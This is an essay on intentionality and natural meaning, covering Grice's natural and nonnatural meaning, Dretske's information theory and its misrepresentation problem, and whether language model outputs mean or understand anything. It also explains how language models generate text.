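# Whether meaning requires a mind that can draw inferences, and whether machines can mean or understand

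## What it is for a thought or a word to be about something

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". A belief about icebergs has this property, as do sentences, maps and pictures, but an iceberg does not. Philosophers have disputed the source of intentionality since the late nineteenth century. Some hold that physical causes alone can make one thing be about another, and others that this requires a mind that grasps what follows from what. The dispute also matters for computer programs that write fluent prose, since it is unclear whether their words mean anything except to the people who read them.

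Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, distinguish between an agent referring to something and written words referring to it. They use cases like the following. A biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by hand. Years later, the page falls into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. A language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text, prints the same sentence in answer to a question. The biographer and her words both refer to Shakespeare. The photocopier doesn't refer to anyone, but the name on its copy still refers to Shakespeare because a causal chain connects the copy to the biographer's writing. If wind blew sand into the shape of the same sentence, nobody would mean anything by it, and Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sand wouldn't mean anything either.

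Whether a language model's text has meaning is disputed. Lederman and Mahowald argue that much of it, including sentences nobody has written before, can inherit meaning from human writing much as the photocopy does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that it has even this inherited meaning. When someone says "bat", the word means the animal rather than the piece of sports equipment because the speaker intends the animal, and in their view a model has no intentions.

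### Content, and the two marks of aboutness

The word "intentionality" comes from a Latin verb for aiming or pointing, and it applies to all mental states that point at something, of which an intention to act is just one. The content of such a state is what it represents, such as that it is raining. Content differs from reference, which is the things a word picks out. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pick out exactly the same animals but describe them differently. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, adds the example of the name "Zeus", which has a content but refers to nothing, so it purports to be about something but is not.

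Modern discussion starts from Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), which claimed that every mental phenomenon, and no physical one, is directed at an object. Debate since then has centred on two marks of this directedness, though the second owes more to Gottlob Frege and Roderick Chisholm than to Brentano's text.

One mark of aboutness is that a thought can be about something that does not exist. A person can want a two-ton diamond in a world without any. She wants the diamond itself, not her idea of it, which does exist. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that she already has the idea and still wants the diamond.

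The other mark is that a thought is about a thing under one description and not another. Suppose Jones is the Mad Strangler, but his friends don't know it. A friend who hopes Jones will marry her sister does not, in any ordinary sense, hope that the Mad Strangler will.

Ordinary causal relations seem to lack both features. Brentano wrote in a 1911 appendix, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, that one thing can cause another only if both exist, whereas thinking of something requires only that the thinker exist. Causal claims also stay true when we swap one name for another name of the same thing. If Jones is the Mad Strangler and Jones knocked over the lamp, then the Mad Strangler knocked over the lamp, whatever anybody believes.

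The contrast is not sharp, because what a physical device indicates also depends to some extent on how things are described. A compass needle lines up with the North Pole by a law of nature. Polar bears live around the Pole too, but no law puts them there, so the compass carries information about the Pole and none about the bears. Belief depends more on description. Where a law ties current to voltage, an instrument that indicates one also indicates the other, but a person who has never heard of the law can believe that a current is flowing and have no belief about voltage. Causal explanations can also depend on description. Mammals run a greater risk of heart failure than flatworms because they have hearts, and it would be odd to say "because they have kidneys".

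So sensitivity to description does not by itself separate minds from matter. A more promising mark looks to be that thoughts can be about what is not there, and so can be wrong. Smoke "means" fire, in the sense called natural meaning, only where there is fire, but a person can believe in a fire that never started. Not every mental state can be wrong in this way, since knowledge is surely a state of mind and nobody can know that there is a fire unless there is one. A causal theory most needs to explain belief, especially false belief.

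### Whose aboutness it is

An obvious objection to Brentano's claim that only mental things have intentionality is that words and maps have it too, and they are not mental. The usual reply is that their intentionality comes from minds. On the view that Dennett and Haugeland set out, the ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about him use them to communicate. This kind of aboutness is called derived intentionality. A state has original intentionality if its aboutness does not come from anyone interpreting, designing or using it. Speaks describes original intentionality as aboutness that no other aboutness explains.

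If language gets its meaning from thought, we need an account of how. The best-known one, which goes back to Paul Grice, has two steps. First, what a speaker means by an utterance depends on the belief she intends to produce in her hearers by getting them to recognise that intention. Second, what an expression means in a community depends on what speakers mean, or would mean, by using it. Critics object that people also use words when thinking alone, with no hearer to influence. Many philosophers still expect some account of this kind to succeed, which would leave the original intentionality of thought to be explained.

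Dennett and Haugeland doubt that human thoughts have any underived meaning to contrast with the borrowed meaning that machines seem to have. They illustrate the contrast with a computer that holds an encyclopedia and answers typed questions. A naive user may feel that someone is there, but on the view they resist, the program is still a reference book with a better index. They call this view a persuasive theme and not really an argument.

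Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, accepts the contrast and classes the intentionality of language models as borrowed. Someone who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" is mistaken if there is no dog, whereas a thermometer that shows 22 °C in a cold room is only malfunctioning. Keshet calls the original kind intrinsic intentionality, and his definition has two conditions. The aboutness must not depend on outside interpretation, and it must be meaningful *for the subject* that has it. A state could meet the first condition but not the second if it had its content independently of any interpreter but meant nothing to the creature that had it.

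### Content without understanding or consciousness

Words can have content that whoever produces them does not understand. The accidental photocopy shows this, and so does a human case from Hattiangadi and Schoubye. Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, but cannot tell whether the speaker meant the animal or a cricket bat. Asked later, she says, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." The first speaker's intention gives her report a definite content, but Sita does not know what it is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for machines. Even if a model's words have truth conditions because they map onto states of the world, as the philosopher Grindrod argues, it would not follow that the model produces them intentionally or has any mental properties.

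A mental state may also have content without being conscious, that is, without there being anything it is like to be in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes an experiment on blindsight, a condition in which people respond to things they report not seeing. The subjects looked at two drawings of a house, identical except that one showed a fire in the affected part of their visual field. They insisted they could see no difference, but when pressed to say which house they would rather live in, they chose the one without the fire more often than chance would predict.

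The experiment gives some support to the claim that a single state can represent fire without being conscious, though reports are an imperfect guide to experience. It does not show that a creature with no consciousness could represent anything, because the people tested had plenty of other conscious states. John Searle, who ties the mental to consciousness, accepts that people have beliefs they are not attending to, but holds that such beliefs must be able to become conscious.

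### Causing a belief and supporting it

Suppose a blow to the head causes a man to believe that it is raining. The blow explains why he has the belief but gives him no reason to hold it. His neighbour believes that it is raining because she has noticed people coming in with wet umbrellas. What she noticed caused her belief and also gives her a reason to hold it.

Causation is a relation between events or states, whereas support is a relation between contents, so evidence can support a conclusion without causing anyone to draw it. For example, the fact that people are coming in with wet umbrellas supports the claim that it is raining, even if nobody notices the umbrellas or forms a belief about the weather.

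Inference requires that one belief support another and also cause it in the right way. Suppose the man does notice the wet umbrellas, trips over one in his surprise and hits his head, and the blow makes him believe that it is raining. His belief about the umbrellas supports his belief about the rain and, through the fall, caused it, but he has not inferred anything.

According to Paul Boghossian's taking condition, to infer is to take one's premises to support one's conclusion and to draw it for that reason. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that many philosophers and cognitive scientists find such accounts too intellectual, because they rule out most of the reasoning that animals do and that people do without noticing. These critics instead try to identify inference by the kind of causal process that leads from premises to conclusion. A process that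 passes from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", whatever P and Q are about, is a better candidate for inference than a habit of following "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", which depends on those particular words.

### Three claims about meaning and inference

The thesis that meaning requires a mind that grasps inferences has three possible readings, and much of the argument over it comes from people shifting between them.

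The claim that meaning requires a mind that can draw inferences may be a claim about interpreters, namely that signs mean something only to someone who can infer from them. A walker who sees smoke on a ridge can infer that there is a fire, so the smoke means something to the walker but not to the ridge. If "means something to" just means "informs", hardly anyone will object. The claim becomes contentious if it implies that the smoke had no meaning before the walker arrived.

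The claim that meaning requires inference may instead be that a state has content only if the creature or system that has it can reason with it. Kant argued along these lines that nobody apprehends a material object without understanding causation. Someone who did not expect the object to move when pushed, or to bounce back from a wall, would not be apprehending it as a material object. Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom developed the idea in the twentieth century. Its best-known difficulty is that if concepts depend on one another, they also change together. Beliefs change daily, so on a strict version nobody could think the same thought about horses on Monday and on Tuesday. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore avoid this problem by making each concept depend only on its tie to things in the world. But they then seem committed to saying that a person could have the concept of a horse with no idea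 what an animal is, which their opponents find just as hard to accept.

Or the claim may be about transitions between thoughts, that reasoning is more than one state causing another. This assumes that the thoughts have content. A philosopher could accept it and still allow that creatures that never reason have states with content.

An argument against meaning in machines usually relies on both the claim about owners and the claim about transitions. The argument is that nothing has contents of its own unless it can reason with them, that reasoning is more than states causing states, and that a computer has only states causing states, so it has no contents of its own. Anyone who thinks that causal laws or biological functions supply content will reject the first premise. Others will reject the second, because they think the right sort of causation is reasoning. A brain, described physically,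 also consists of states causing states, so anyone who uses the argument must explain what else the brain has.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units arranged in layers, with numerical weights on the connections between them. Software splits the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector for "bat" starts out the same in every sentence. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, with more from those the network scores as more relevant. So the vector for "bat" ends up different after "the cave was home to a" than after "the umpire inspected the".

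The network finishes by giving every token in its vocabulary a score *z*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a number that the person running the model can set. If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at a temperature of 0.5. The program either picks the most probable token or draws one at random, often from the few most probable. It then adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The same question can get different answers because of the random draw.

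The weights come from training. In pretraining, engineers run the network over websites, books, articles and code, often trillions of words in total. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that comes next. This objective is defined without reference to truth or the things that words stand for, and Keshet concludes that the resulting skill is pattern recognition without any grasp of meaning. Millière and Buckner call one step toward that conclusion the redescription fallacy, which is to infer from the fact that engineers trained a system to predict tokens that predicting tokens is all it does. The objective determines how the network is scored, but not what it must keep track of to score well.

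Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably. Engineers then train it further on examples of good answers to prompts, and on human rankings that favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This later training commonly uses text that the model has sampled and that people or automatic checks then grade, so Keshet's claim that models do not sample during training holds for pretraining but not for training as a whole. The most advanced models are also trained to write out a series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Each token of the trace becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can solve problems that need more sequential steps than one pass through the network can handle.

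## Natural signs: does smoke mean fire if nobody can infer it?

Suppose smoke rises over an uninhabited island and nobody ever sees it. Philosophers who ask whether this smoke means fire usually start from a distinction in Grice's *Meaning* (1957) between two uses of the word "mean". A doctor uses the word in one way when she says "Those spots mean measles," and a passenger uses it in another when he says that three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full.

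Grice's main test is whether a speaker can go on to deny the thing meant. He "cannot say" "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles", because the second half contradicts the first. If a boy turns out not to have measles, his spots did not mean measles, whatever a doctor thought. But a passenger can say without contradiction that three rings of a bus's bell mean the bus is full, then add that the conductor has made a mistake and the bus is half empty. Grice calls the meaning of the spots natural and that of the rings nonnatural.

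His other four tests separate the two cases in the same way. If the rings mean that the bus is full, then somebody, namely the conductor, meant that by them or should have. We can also talk about "what was meant by" the rings, and we can put their meaning in quotation marks, since they mean "the bus is full". None of this holds for the spots. But we can restate the claim about the spots as a claim about facts: the fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles. The fact that the bell has rung three times may also mean that the bus is full, if the conductor is reliable, but that is a further claim and does not give the meaning of the rings.

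Things people make, such as photographs and statements, can also have natural meaning. Grice imagines showing Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X. Mr X would draw the same conclusion if he came across the photograph by accident, so Grice denies that the photograph has any nonnatural meaning. A drawing of the same scene would affect Mr X differently if he thought the artist was only doodling. A single utterance can have both kinds of meaning. In an example of Fred Dretske's, Herman's statement that he won't come to a party means only that he won't come, but it may also carry the information that he dislikes the host, or that he can speak English.

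### Cases that fit the distinction badly

Grice's main test applies to particular cases, so it has the odd result that if two children have identical spots and only one has measles, only that child's spots mean measles. As a type, such spots do not naturally mean measles. Some animal signals seem to fit neither of Grice's categories. Vervet monkeys, for example, have a call that usually goes with an approaching eagle, but a monkey may give it in play. The call therefore does not guarantee an eagle, and no convention gives it a meaning either.

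The philosopher David Cole argues that instruments that display information in words also make it harder to separate natural from nonnatural meaning. A dashboard that lights up the words "LOW FUEL" would be an example. One response to such cases is to treat the two kinds of meaning as ends of a scale, with signs tied to things by strict law at one end, purely conventional signs at the other, and monkey calls somewhere between.

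The dashboard example does not seem to require a scale. English conventions make its words mean that fuel is low, even when the sensor is broken, while its lighting up carries information about the tank when the sensor works. These are two separate relations in the same object. The monkey's call is a harder case, but the strength of a correlation still seems to be the wrong thing to measure. An honest speaker's words may match the facts more reliably than any monkey's call does, and her rare mistakes are still false statements.

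### Dretske's definition of information

Grice's tests sort the cases but do not explain what makes spots mean measles. Dretske proposed an explanation in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) and set out its main steps in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). He starts from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which measures how much information an event generates by how many possibilities it eliminates.

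*The Informational Turn in Philosophy* (Adams, 2003) gives a version of Dretske's example. An employer chooses one of eight equally likely candidates. Narrowing eight candidates to one takes three halvings, so the choice generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. Suppose she chooses Susan, and a clerk then enters a name on the employment form. If the choice determines the entry, the form carries 3 bits about the choice. If the clerk enters "Tony" by mistake, his entry also generates 3 bits, because it picks one name out of eight, but all 3 are noise, meaning that they do not depend on the employer's choice. Subtracting the noise leaves no information about the choice.

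An amount of information is not yet a content, since any choice from eight equally likely candidates generates 3 bits, whoever wins. For content, Dretske gives this definition:

A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

Here *s* is the source, *F* is a condition it may be in, and *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given its reading, the probability that there is petrol is 1. The second clause excludes information the receiver already has, so if the driver knew there was petrol before looking, the reading does not inform her of it.

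These probabilities must reflect a lawful connection, not a coincidence. If a man's phone rang, purely by coincidence, every time a stranger across town dialled a certain number, the ringing would carry no information about the stranger. Dretske makes a similar point about a broken clock in a later paper, *The Metaphysics of Information*. The clock shows the right time twice a day, but nobody can learn the time from it even then, because its hands would be in the same place whatever the time was.

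Dretske gives three reasons for his severe requirement that the probability be 1. First, if the threshold were 0.9, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is large. It would then carry both pieces of information but not the information that the ball is red and large, because the probability of both is only about 0.83 if the two are independent. Second, a copy of a copy should carry what the original carried, which Dretske calls the xerox principle, but two links of 0.91 can yield an overall probability below 0.9. Third, if someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know from this alone that it is red. Dretske thinks that information is what a person needs in order to know, so he concludes that nobody has the information that it is red either.

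### The shell game

Dretske's shell game shows what *k* does. A peanut lies under one of four shells. Anna turns over shells 1 and 2 and finds nothing. Ben, who knows the rules but missed those two moves, joins her, and they turn over shell 3, which is also empty.

For Anna, the probability that the peanut was under shell 4 had already risen to 1/2, and seeing that shell 3 is empty raises it to 1. Relative to what she knows, the empty shell carries the information that the peanut is under shell 4. Ben sees the same empty shell but still has three shells to choose from, so for him the probability rises only from 1/4 to 1/3. Relative to what he knows, the empty shell does not carry that information. It does carry the information that the peanut is not under shell 3, because the probability of that rises from 3/4 to 1.

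This appears to support the claim that signs mean something only to a mind. The information a signal carries seems to depend on who receives it, and a receiver who knew nothing would apparently learn very little from it.

### The case for an interpreter

One of Grice's own examples of natural meaning hints at the same idea: "Those spots didn't mean anything to me, but to the doctor they meant measles." The doctor can infer measles from the spots and the speaker can't. If "means" is always short for "means to somebody", then the smoke over the deserted island means nothing. John Searle accordingly calls information relative to an observer.

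Daniel Dennett held a related view in 1969. As Adams reports, Dennett wrote that a computer's store counts as holding information only because its users can interpret the output, and that a stimulus has no significance apart from the brain's discrimination of it. But he would credit a system with storing information for itself if its behaviour suited its needs in the circumstances, even if it could not reason. Quite simple animals could pass this test.

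Dretske objects that treating information as something interpreters create gets things "exactly backward". We want to know why people can interpret signals and television sets can't. A theory that starts with interpreters takes this ability for granted, so it cannot use information to explain the ability. On his view, information existed before minds did, and minds developed out of it.

The objection is about the order of explanation, and Searle could accept it without giving anything up. If information depends on interpreters, it cannot be used to explain them. Dretske's side therefore needs an independent reason to think that information exists without interpreters, and Adams offers one. Fingerprints on a gun may carry information about who fired it before anyone lifts them. Some investigator has to be the first to learn that information, and what that investigator learns was already there.

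A defender of Searle can reply that there was only a correlation, which became information when somebody used it. The two sides then agree about the fingerprints and disagree only about whether to call the correlation "information" before anyone uses it. The disagreement is about more than the word if the relation itself depends on what people know or believe, and *k* is the obvious reason to think that it does.

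### Does *k* bring in a mind?

A common criticism is that Dretske explains knowledge as belief caused by information, yet his definition of information refers to what the receiver already knows, which he labels *k*. Dretske calls *k* a "minor concession" to ordinary ways of talking and says that we can remove it by applying the definition again, because the receiver learned whatever she knows from earlier signals that also carried information. Suppose a chess player has learned from earlier signals that her opponent's knight must be on one of two squares, because his own pieces fill the others it could have reached. Learning that the knight is not on one of the two then carries the information that it is on the other.

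Scarantino (2015) writes in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that, as far as he knows, nobody has spelled out how the repeated application is supposed to work. The Informational Turn's blog post *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information* suggests starting by treating the turning over of shells 1, 2 and 3 as one long signal. That signal would carry the information that the peanut is under shell 4, whatever Anna remembers.

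This removes Anna's memory but not everything that was in *k*. Finding three shells empty shows where the peanut is only if there is a peanut under one of the four, and turning them over did not establish that. The signals that taught Anna the rules could be added, but she could make sense of those only against a further background. The process has to stop at something that no signal supplied, such as a regularity in the environment that the theory treats as fixed.

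Another way to avoid *k* is to define information without it. On one such theory, a signal carries the information that *s* is *F* if the signal would not have occurred had *s* not been *F*. But in the shell game, if the peanut had not been under shell 4, it might have been under shell 1 or shell 2, and shell 3 would still have been empty. The theory therefore implies that the empty third shell does not inform Anna where the peanut is, when it plainly does. Scarantino's *Shell games, information, and counterfactuals* (2008) makes this objection in general form, arguing that the theory misses genuine cases of information. *Counterfactuals vs. conditional probabilities* adds that the theory fails the conjunction test Dretske used to defend his threshold of 1.

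So it seems best to keep *k* and ask what it involves. In a 1988 passage that Scarantino quotes, Dretske compared the matter to weight. A person weighs less on the moon than on earth, but once the place is fixed, so is the weight, whatever anyone thinks. In the same way, an empty third shell locates the peanut relative to the fact that shells 1 and 2 are empty, and it would do so even if Anna had never been born. Her knowledge determines which of many such relations she can use.

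Scarantino describes information as both dependent on minds and objective, since he ties it to what some possible recipient could learn. But he also replaces "background knowledge" with "background data", propositions that nobody needs to know. Information then seems to depend very little on minds. Whether one proposition makes another more probable given a third doesn't depend on anyone existing, any more than the validity of an argument does.

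This holds only if the probabilities are objective. If they were somebody's degrees of confidence, information would still depend on minds, even with *k* removed. As The Informational Turn notes, Dretske assumes an objective interpretation without arguing for it, and grants that the formal definition would work about as well with a subjective one. The shell game doesn't settle the matter in his favour, because the peanut is already under shell 4 when the game starts. A probability of 1/4 must therefore describe either how often such arrangements turn out that way or how confident a newcomer should be.

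### Which possibilities count

The requirement of probability 1 is a better reason to suspect that information depends on observers. A voltmeter's spring might weaken, or a prankster might interfere with the needle. If such possibilities count, hardly any reading makes anything certain, so hardly any signal carries information. Dretske replies that we have to hold some conditions fixed before we can ask what varies with what. He calls these channel conditions and sets the probability that they fail at zero.

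Something must settle which conditions those are, and Dretske grants that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in this. He replies that ordinary talk of knowledge has the same element, and compares it to calling a refrigerator empty even though it contains air molecules. But a refrigerator is empty by the standards of people who want food, and if information also needs standards that come from people's interests, it depends on those interests more than Dretske wanted. He can still say that, once the standard is set, the facts determine whether the refrigerator is empty or the needle carries information. But he needs to explain how the standard could be set for the first creatures that used information, which had no practice of talking about knowledge.

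### Carrying information and being able to use it

Reading a sign still takes some ability. Dretske describes a novice who watches litmus paper change colour and has no idea what this indicates about the liquid. The paper carries the information, but he needs to know some chemistry to learn it from the paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* says that we must be aware of the correlation between smoke and fire to get from smoke to fire.

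The Informational Turn considers a definition on which *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* only if a receiver can infer it from *r* and *k*. Smoke would then carry information about fire only to someone who knows that smoke comes from fire. This definition gives the observer a place in the theory, but it makes it harder to describe what the novice gains when he learns chemistry. We would naturally say that he can now read something that was already there when he watched the paper before.

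It is also not obvious that using information always requires inference. Suppose a friend has agreed to signal her arrival with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. Dretske says that the information that she has arrived causes a belief when this pattern of knocks produces the belief. The knocks may also frighten a fly, but the information plays no part in that, because any knocking about as loud would have frightened it. Dretske designed this account so that a frog or a dog could know things by perception without having reasons or evidence. A rat that has learned to freeze when it hears a bell that precedes a shock also responds to what the bell indicates. A theory of information can leave open whether the rat infers that a shock is coming.

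The claim that signs mean something only to someone who can infer from them is therefore true of people like the walker, who come to believe there is a fire by reasoning from smoke. But it has little support as a claim about what makes the smoke a sign of fire. The smoke over the island means fire in Grice's sense because a fire is producing it and, in those surroundings, nothing else would.

### Information without certainty

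Many philosophers think that under Dretske's requirement of probability 1, almost no signal would carry information. Children ring doorbells and run away, so a ring does not guarantee a visitor. People sometimes frown when they are not angry. Scarantino points out that biologists and psychologists describe alarm calls and facial expressions as carrying information, and that Dretske's definition fits almost none of the cases they mean.

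Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, propose that a natural signal carries information about something when it makes that thing more probable. Smoke carries information about fire if

P(fire | smoke) > P(fire | no smoke).

On this definition a signal can carry information about a fire when there isn't one. Scarantino's later paper adds background data to the formula and counts lowered probabilities as well as raised ones. He measures the change as the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. In his example a source has four equally likely states, and a signal raises the probability of one from 0.25 to 0.8 and lowers the others to 0.07, 0.07 and 0.06. The first state gains log₂(0.8/0.25), or about 1.7 bits, and each of the others loses roughly 2.

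He insists that a full account of a signal's content should give both the changes in probability and the final probabilities, because a signal can raise a probability a lot and still leave it low. A symptom that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, in favour of the disease, but the patient almost certainly doesn't have it.

Under the weaker definition, receiving information does not generally give anyone knowledge in the traditional sense. Scarantino accepts this and gives up Dretske's plan to explain knowledge by information. The xerox principle also fails. Learning that an animal is a penguin makes it more probable that it is a bird, and learning that it is a bird makes it more probable that it flies, but learning that it is a penguin does not make it more probable that it flies. The increase in probability does pass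 along a chain in which each copy depends only on the copy before it, though it shrinks at every imperfect step.

These losses seem acceptable in a theory of the information available to animals. The weaker definition also makes channel conditions less of a problem, because a doorbell can give the householder information even if pranks are possible.

### Why natural meaning falls short of intentionality

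By Dretske's standard, a compass has a trace of intentionality because it carries information about the Pole but not about the polar bears. Voltmeters and thermometers also have a trace of intentionality. A belief differs from the states of these instruments in two ways.

One problem is that signals carry too much information. Any signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, that it is not a circle, and that it is either a square or a circle. But believing that the figure is a square is different from believing each of these other things. Laws of nature add still more content, as when an instrument cannot indicate current without also indicating voltage.

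The other difference is that information cannot be false. Dretske says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck, whereas a misrepresentation is still a representation. Adams gives the example of someone shouting "Smoke!" The word means smoke even if the person is lying or has mistaken mist for smoke.

Natural signs cannot misrepresent, even if they only make what they indicate more probable. The symptom of the rare disease carries information about the disease even when the patient doesn't have it, because the symptom does make the disease more probable. Similarly, if the walker sees mist over the ridge and concludes there is a fire, only the walker has made a mistake. By Grice's test the mist never meant fire, and on the probabilistic view it at most raised the chance of one. A theory that builds thought out of information therefore has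 to explain misrepresentation, which Dretske tries to do by appeal to functions.

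## Dretske and Millikan: how a signal comes to be able to be wrong

Dretske held in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that a system that gets things right has something like meaning only if it could also get them wrong, which natural signs cannot do. Egan quotes the passage in *How to Think about Mental Content*.

### The disjunction problem

Suppose Mia has a brain state, DOG, that occurs whenever she sees a dog. On the simplest causal theory, DOG is about dogs because dogs cause it. One evening Mia sees a fox, seeing it causes DOG, and she thinks it is a dog. She seems to have made a mistake.

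The simple theory cannot count Mia's thought as a mistake, because foxes at dusk also cause DOG. If dogs cause 95 of every 100 occurrences of DOG and foxes cause the other 5, then when DOG occurs, the probability that a dog is there is 0.95, and the probability that a dog or a fox is there is 1. By Dretske's definition, DOG therefore carries the information that there is a dog or a fox, but not that there is a dog. If the content of DOG is the information it carries, then Mia correctly thought that there was a dog or a fox in the lane.

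Fodor argued in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) that causal theories generally have this problem. If something seems to cause a symbol by mistake, it can be added to the symbol's content as another alternative, joined by "or", and the symbol is then no longer mistaken. Relaxing the requirement of certainty would not help much. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, DOG would carry the information that there is a dog, but it would still correlate better with dogs-or-foxes. A theory that derives content from correlation has no obvious reason to prefer the weaker correlation with dogs.

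Fodor traced the problem to the fact that a cause has to exist. A picture can resemble a unicorn even though unicorns don't exist, but a unicorn can't cause anything. If the presence of whatever caused a thought makes it true, then the thought is true every time it occurs.

### What a child learns

Dretske's first answer, in his 1981 book, was that learning fixes content. In his précis of the book, he compares brain states with the symbols on a map. Blue ink on a map means water because map-makers use it to carry information about water. If a map-maker mistakenly prints a blue patch over dry land, the patch carries no information about water, but it still means that there is water there, because it is a type of symbol used to carry that information.

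Nobody assigns functions to brain states, but Dretske thought that a state acquires one when a child learns a concept. Mia's parents show her dogs and other animals, and correct her until a brain state, DOG, occurs in response to dogs and not to the others. DOG then has the function of responding to the information that something is a dog. When a fox later triggers DOG, the state still has the content it acquired during the lessons, so Mia falsely believes that the fox is a dog.

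Dretske also thought that learning gets rid of the surplus information that natural signs carry. When someone sees a red apple in a white bowl, her experience carries information about the apple's colour and about the bowl. Her belief that it is an apple leaves this information out, and for Dretske, acquiring the concept of an apple means learning to discard it.

The case is harder when a law of nature links two properties. Water contains oxygen atoms, so every sample used to teach a child the concept of water also carries the information that oxygen atoms are present. Dretske replies that we can test the child on rust or air, which contain oxygen atoms but aren't water. If she doesn't respond to them as she does to water, she hasn't learned to detect oxygen.

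### Fodor's objection to the learning period

Fodor doubted that there is a moment when a child stops learning a symbol and starts to use it in earnest. He also pointed out that the answer covers only learned symbols, which would mean that innate information could never be false. But his main objection would stand even if every child's learning period had a clear end.

After the lessons, a fox at dusk causes DOG in Mia. A fox at dusk would presumably have done the same during the lessons. So if we count what would have happened as well as what did, the lessons established a correlation between DOG and dogs-or-foxes. DOG then means "dog or fox", and the belief Mia formed in the lane is true after all.

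Dretske cannot easily reply that only what actually happened in the lessons counts. His own answer about oxygen depends on how a child would respond to rust, even if no one showed her any during the lessons. By the same test, a child who would respond to a fox as she does to a dog has a state sensitive to dogs or foxes.

Dretske could say instead that Mia's parents would have corrected her if she had called a fox a dog. Fodor rejects this reply because it makes content depend on what the teacher intends to reward, and the aim was to explain aboutness without starting from anyone's intentions. Gökel (2018), in *The Trouble of Misrepresentation in Dretske's Information-Theoretic Account*, agrees and concludes that the account of learning conflicts with Dretske's attempt to explain the mind in natural terms.

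That conclusion seems too strong, because correction does not always need a teacher. A child who mistakes a wasp for a fly learns of her error when it stings her, without anyone intending to teach her. Dretske's later theory relies on this kind of correction.

Gökel also objects that Dretske's definition of information rules out misrepresentation, so an account of lessons can explain how mistakes happen but not how they are possible. This objection is less convincing than Fodor's argument. The misprinted map shows that an individual symbol can have the content of its type without carrying the corresponding information. But Dretske had no way to specify the type's content without bringing in a teacher.

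### Why functions seemed to help

Fodor mentions that the diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with both the air temperature and the person's body temperature. Nobody would say that the coin represents the air temperature and gets it wrong when the body warms it. But a thermometer can get the air temperature wrong because measuring it is what a thermometer is for.

But people decide what thermometers are for. Feser (2010) makes the same point about Dretske's example of a faulty doorbell that rings when nobody has pressed the button. We take the ringing to mean, falsely, that someone has pressed the button, because we use doorbells to tell us that. Dretske called this kind of meaning "functional meaning". To use it to explain thought, he needed functions that nobody had assigned.

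In 1984 Fodor also thought that natural functions offered the best hope, but he pointed out a drawback, which he was prepared to accept. If a state's content is whatever causes the state when everything is working as it should, then beliefs formed under those conditions must be true.

It sounds less strange if "everything" includes a creature's surroundings. Mia's eyes and brain may have been working properly when she took the fox for a dog, since the poor light was enough to mislead her. But it is then hard to say which surroundings count as normal without simply choosing those in which she would be right.

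### The bacteria with magnets inside them

In his 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*, Dretske looked for natural functions in very simple organisms. Certain bacteria contain chains of magnetic particles that align them with the earth's magnetic field, like a compass needle. In the Northern Hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so bacteria there that swim towards magnetic north go down, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is toxic to them.

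If someone carries such a bacterium to the Southern Hemisphere, it still swims towards magnetic north, but there the field leads it up into water that may kill it. Whether the magnets have misrepresented anything depends on their function. They have if their function is to indicate where there is oxygen-poor water, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north, which they still do correctly.

The history of the species doesn't appear to settle which of these is the function. The bacteria's ancestors survived because they reached oxygen-poor water, and they reached it because their magnets pointed north. Dretske concluded that such a simple case leaves the content open, since we can always say that the magnets are working properly in a place where following them doesn't lead to oxygen-poor water. Real bacteria may be less simple than his example. In the laboratory, they swim this way in response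 to high oxygen levels, which suggests that they also detect oxygen directly.

Dretske thought that a creature would be different if it could detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones. Suppose an animal enters a certain internal state when it smells a predator or sees the predator's outline, and later learns to enter that state when it hears the predator's call. The predator is the one thing the state has been tied to throughout, because the signs that trigger it have changed. This makes it hard to say that the state only ever indicated "this smell or this outline".

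Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that this appeal to learning still does not show that misrepresentation is possible. One difficulty is that we could say the state indicates "some sign that the animal connects with the others", which includes signs it has not learned yet. The state would then not be in error when a false trail of the predator's scent triggered it.

### How an indicator becomes a belief

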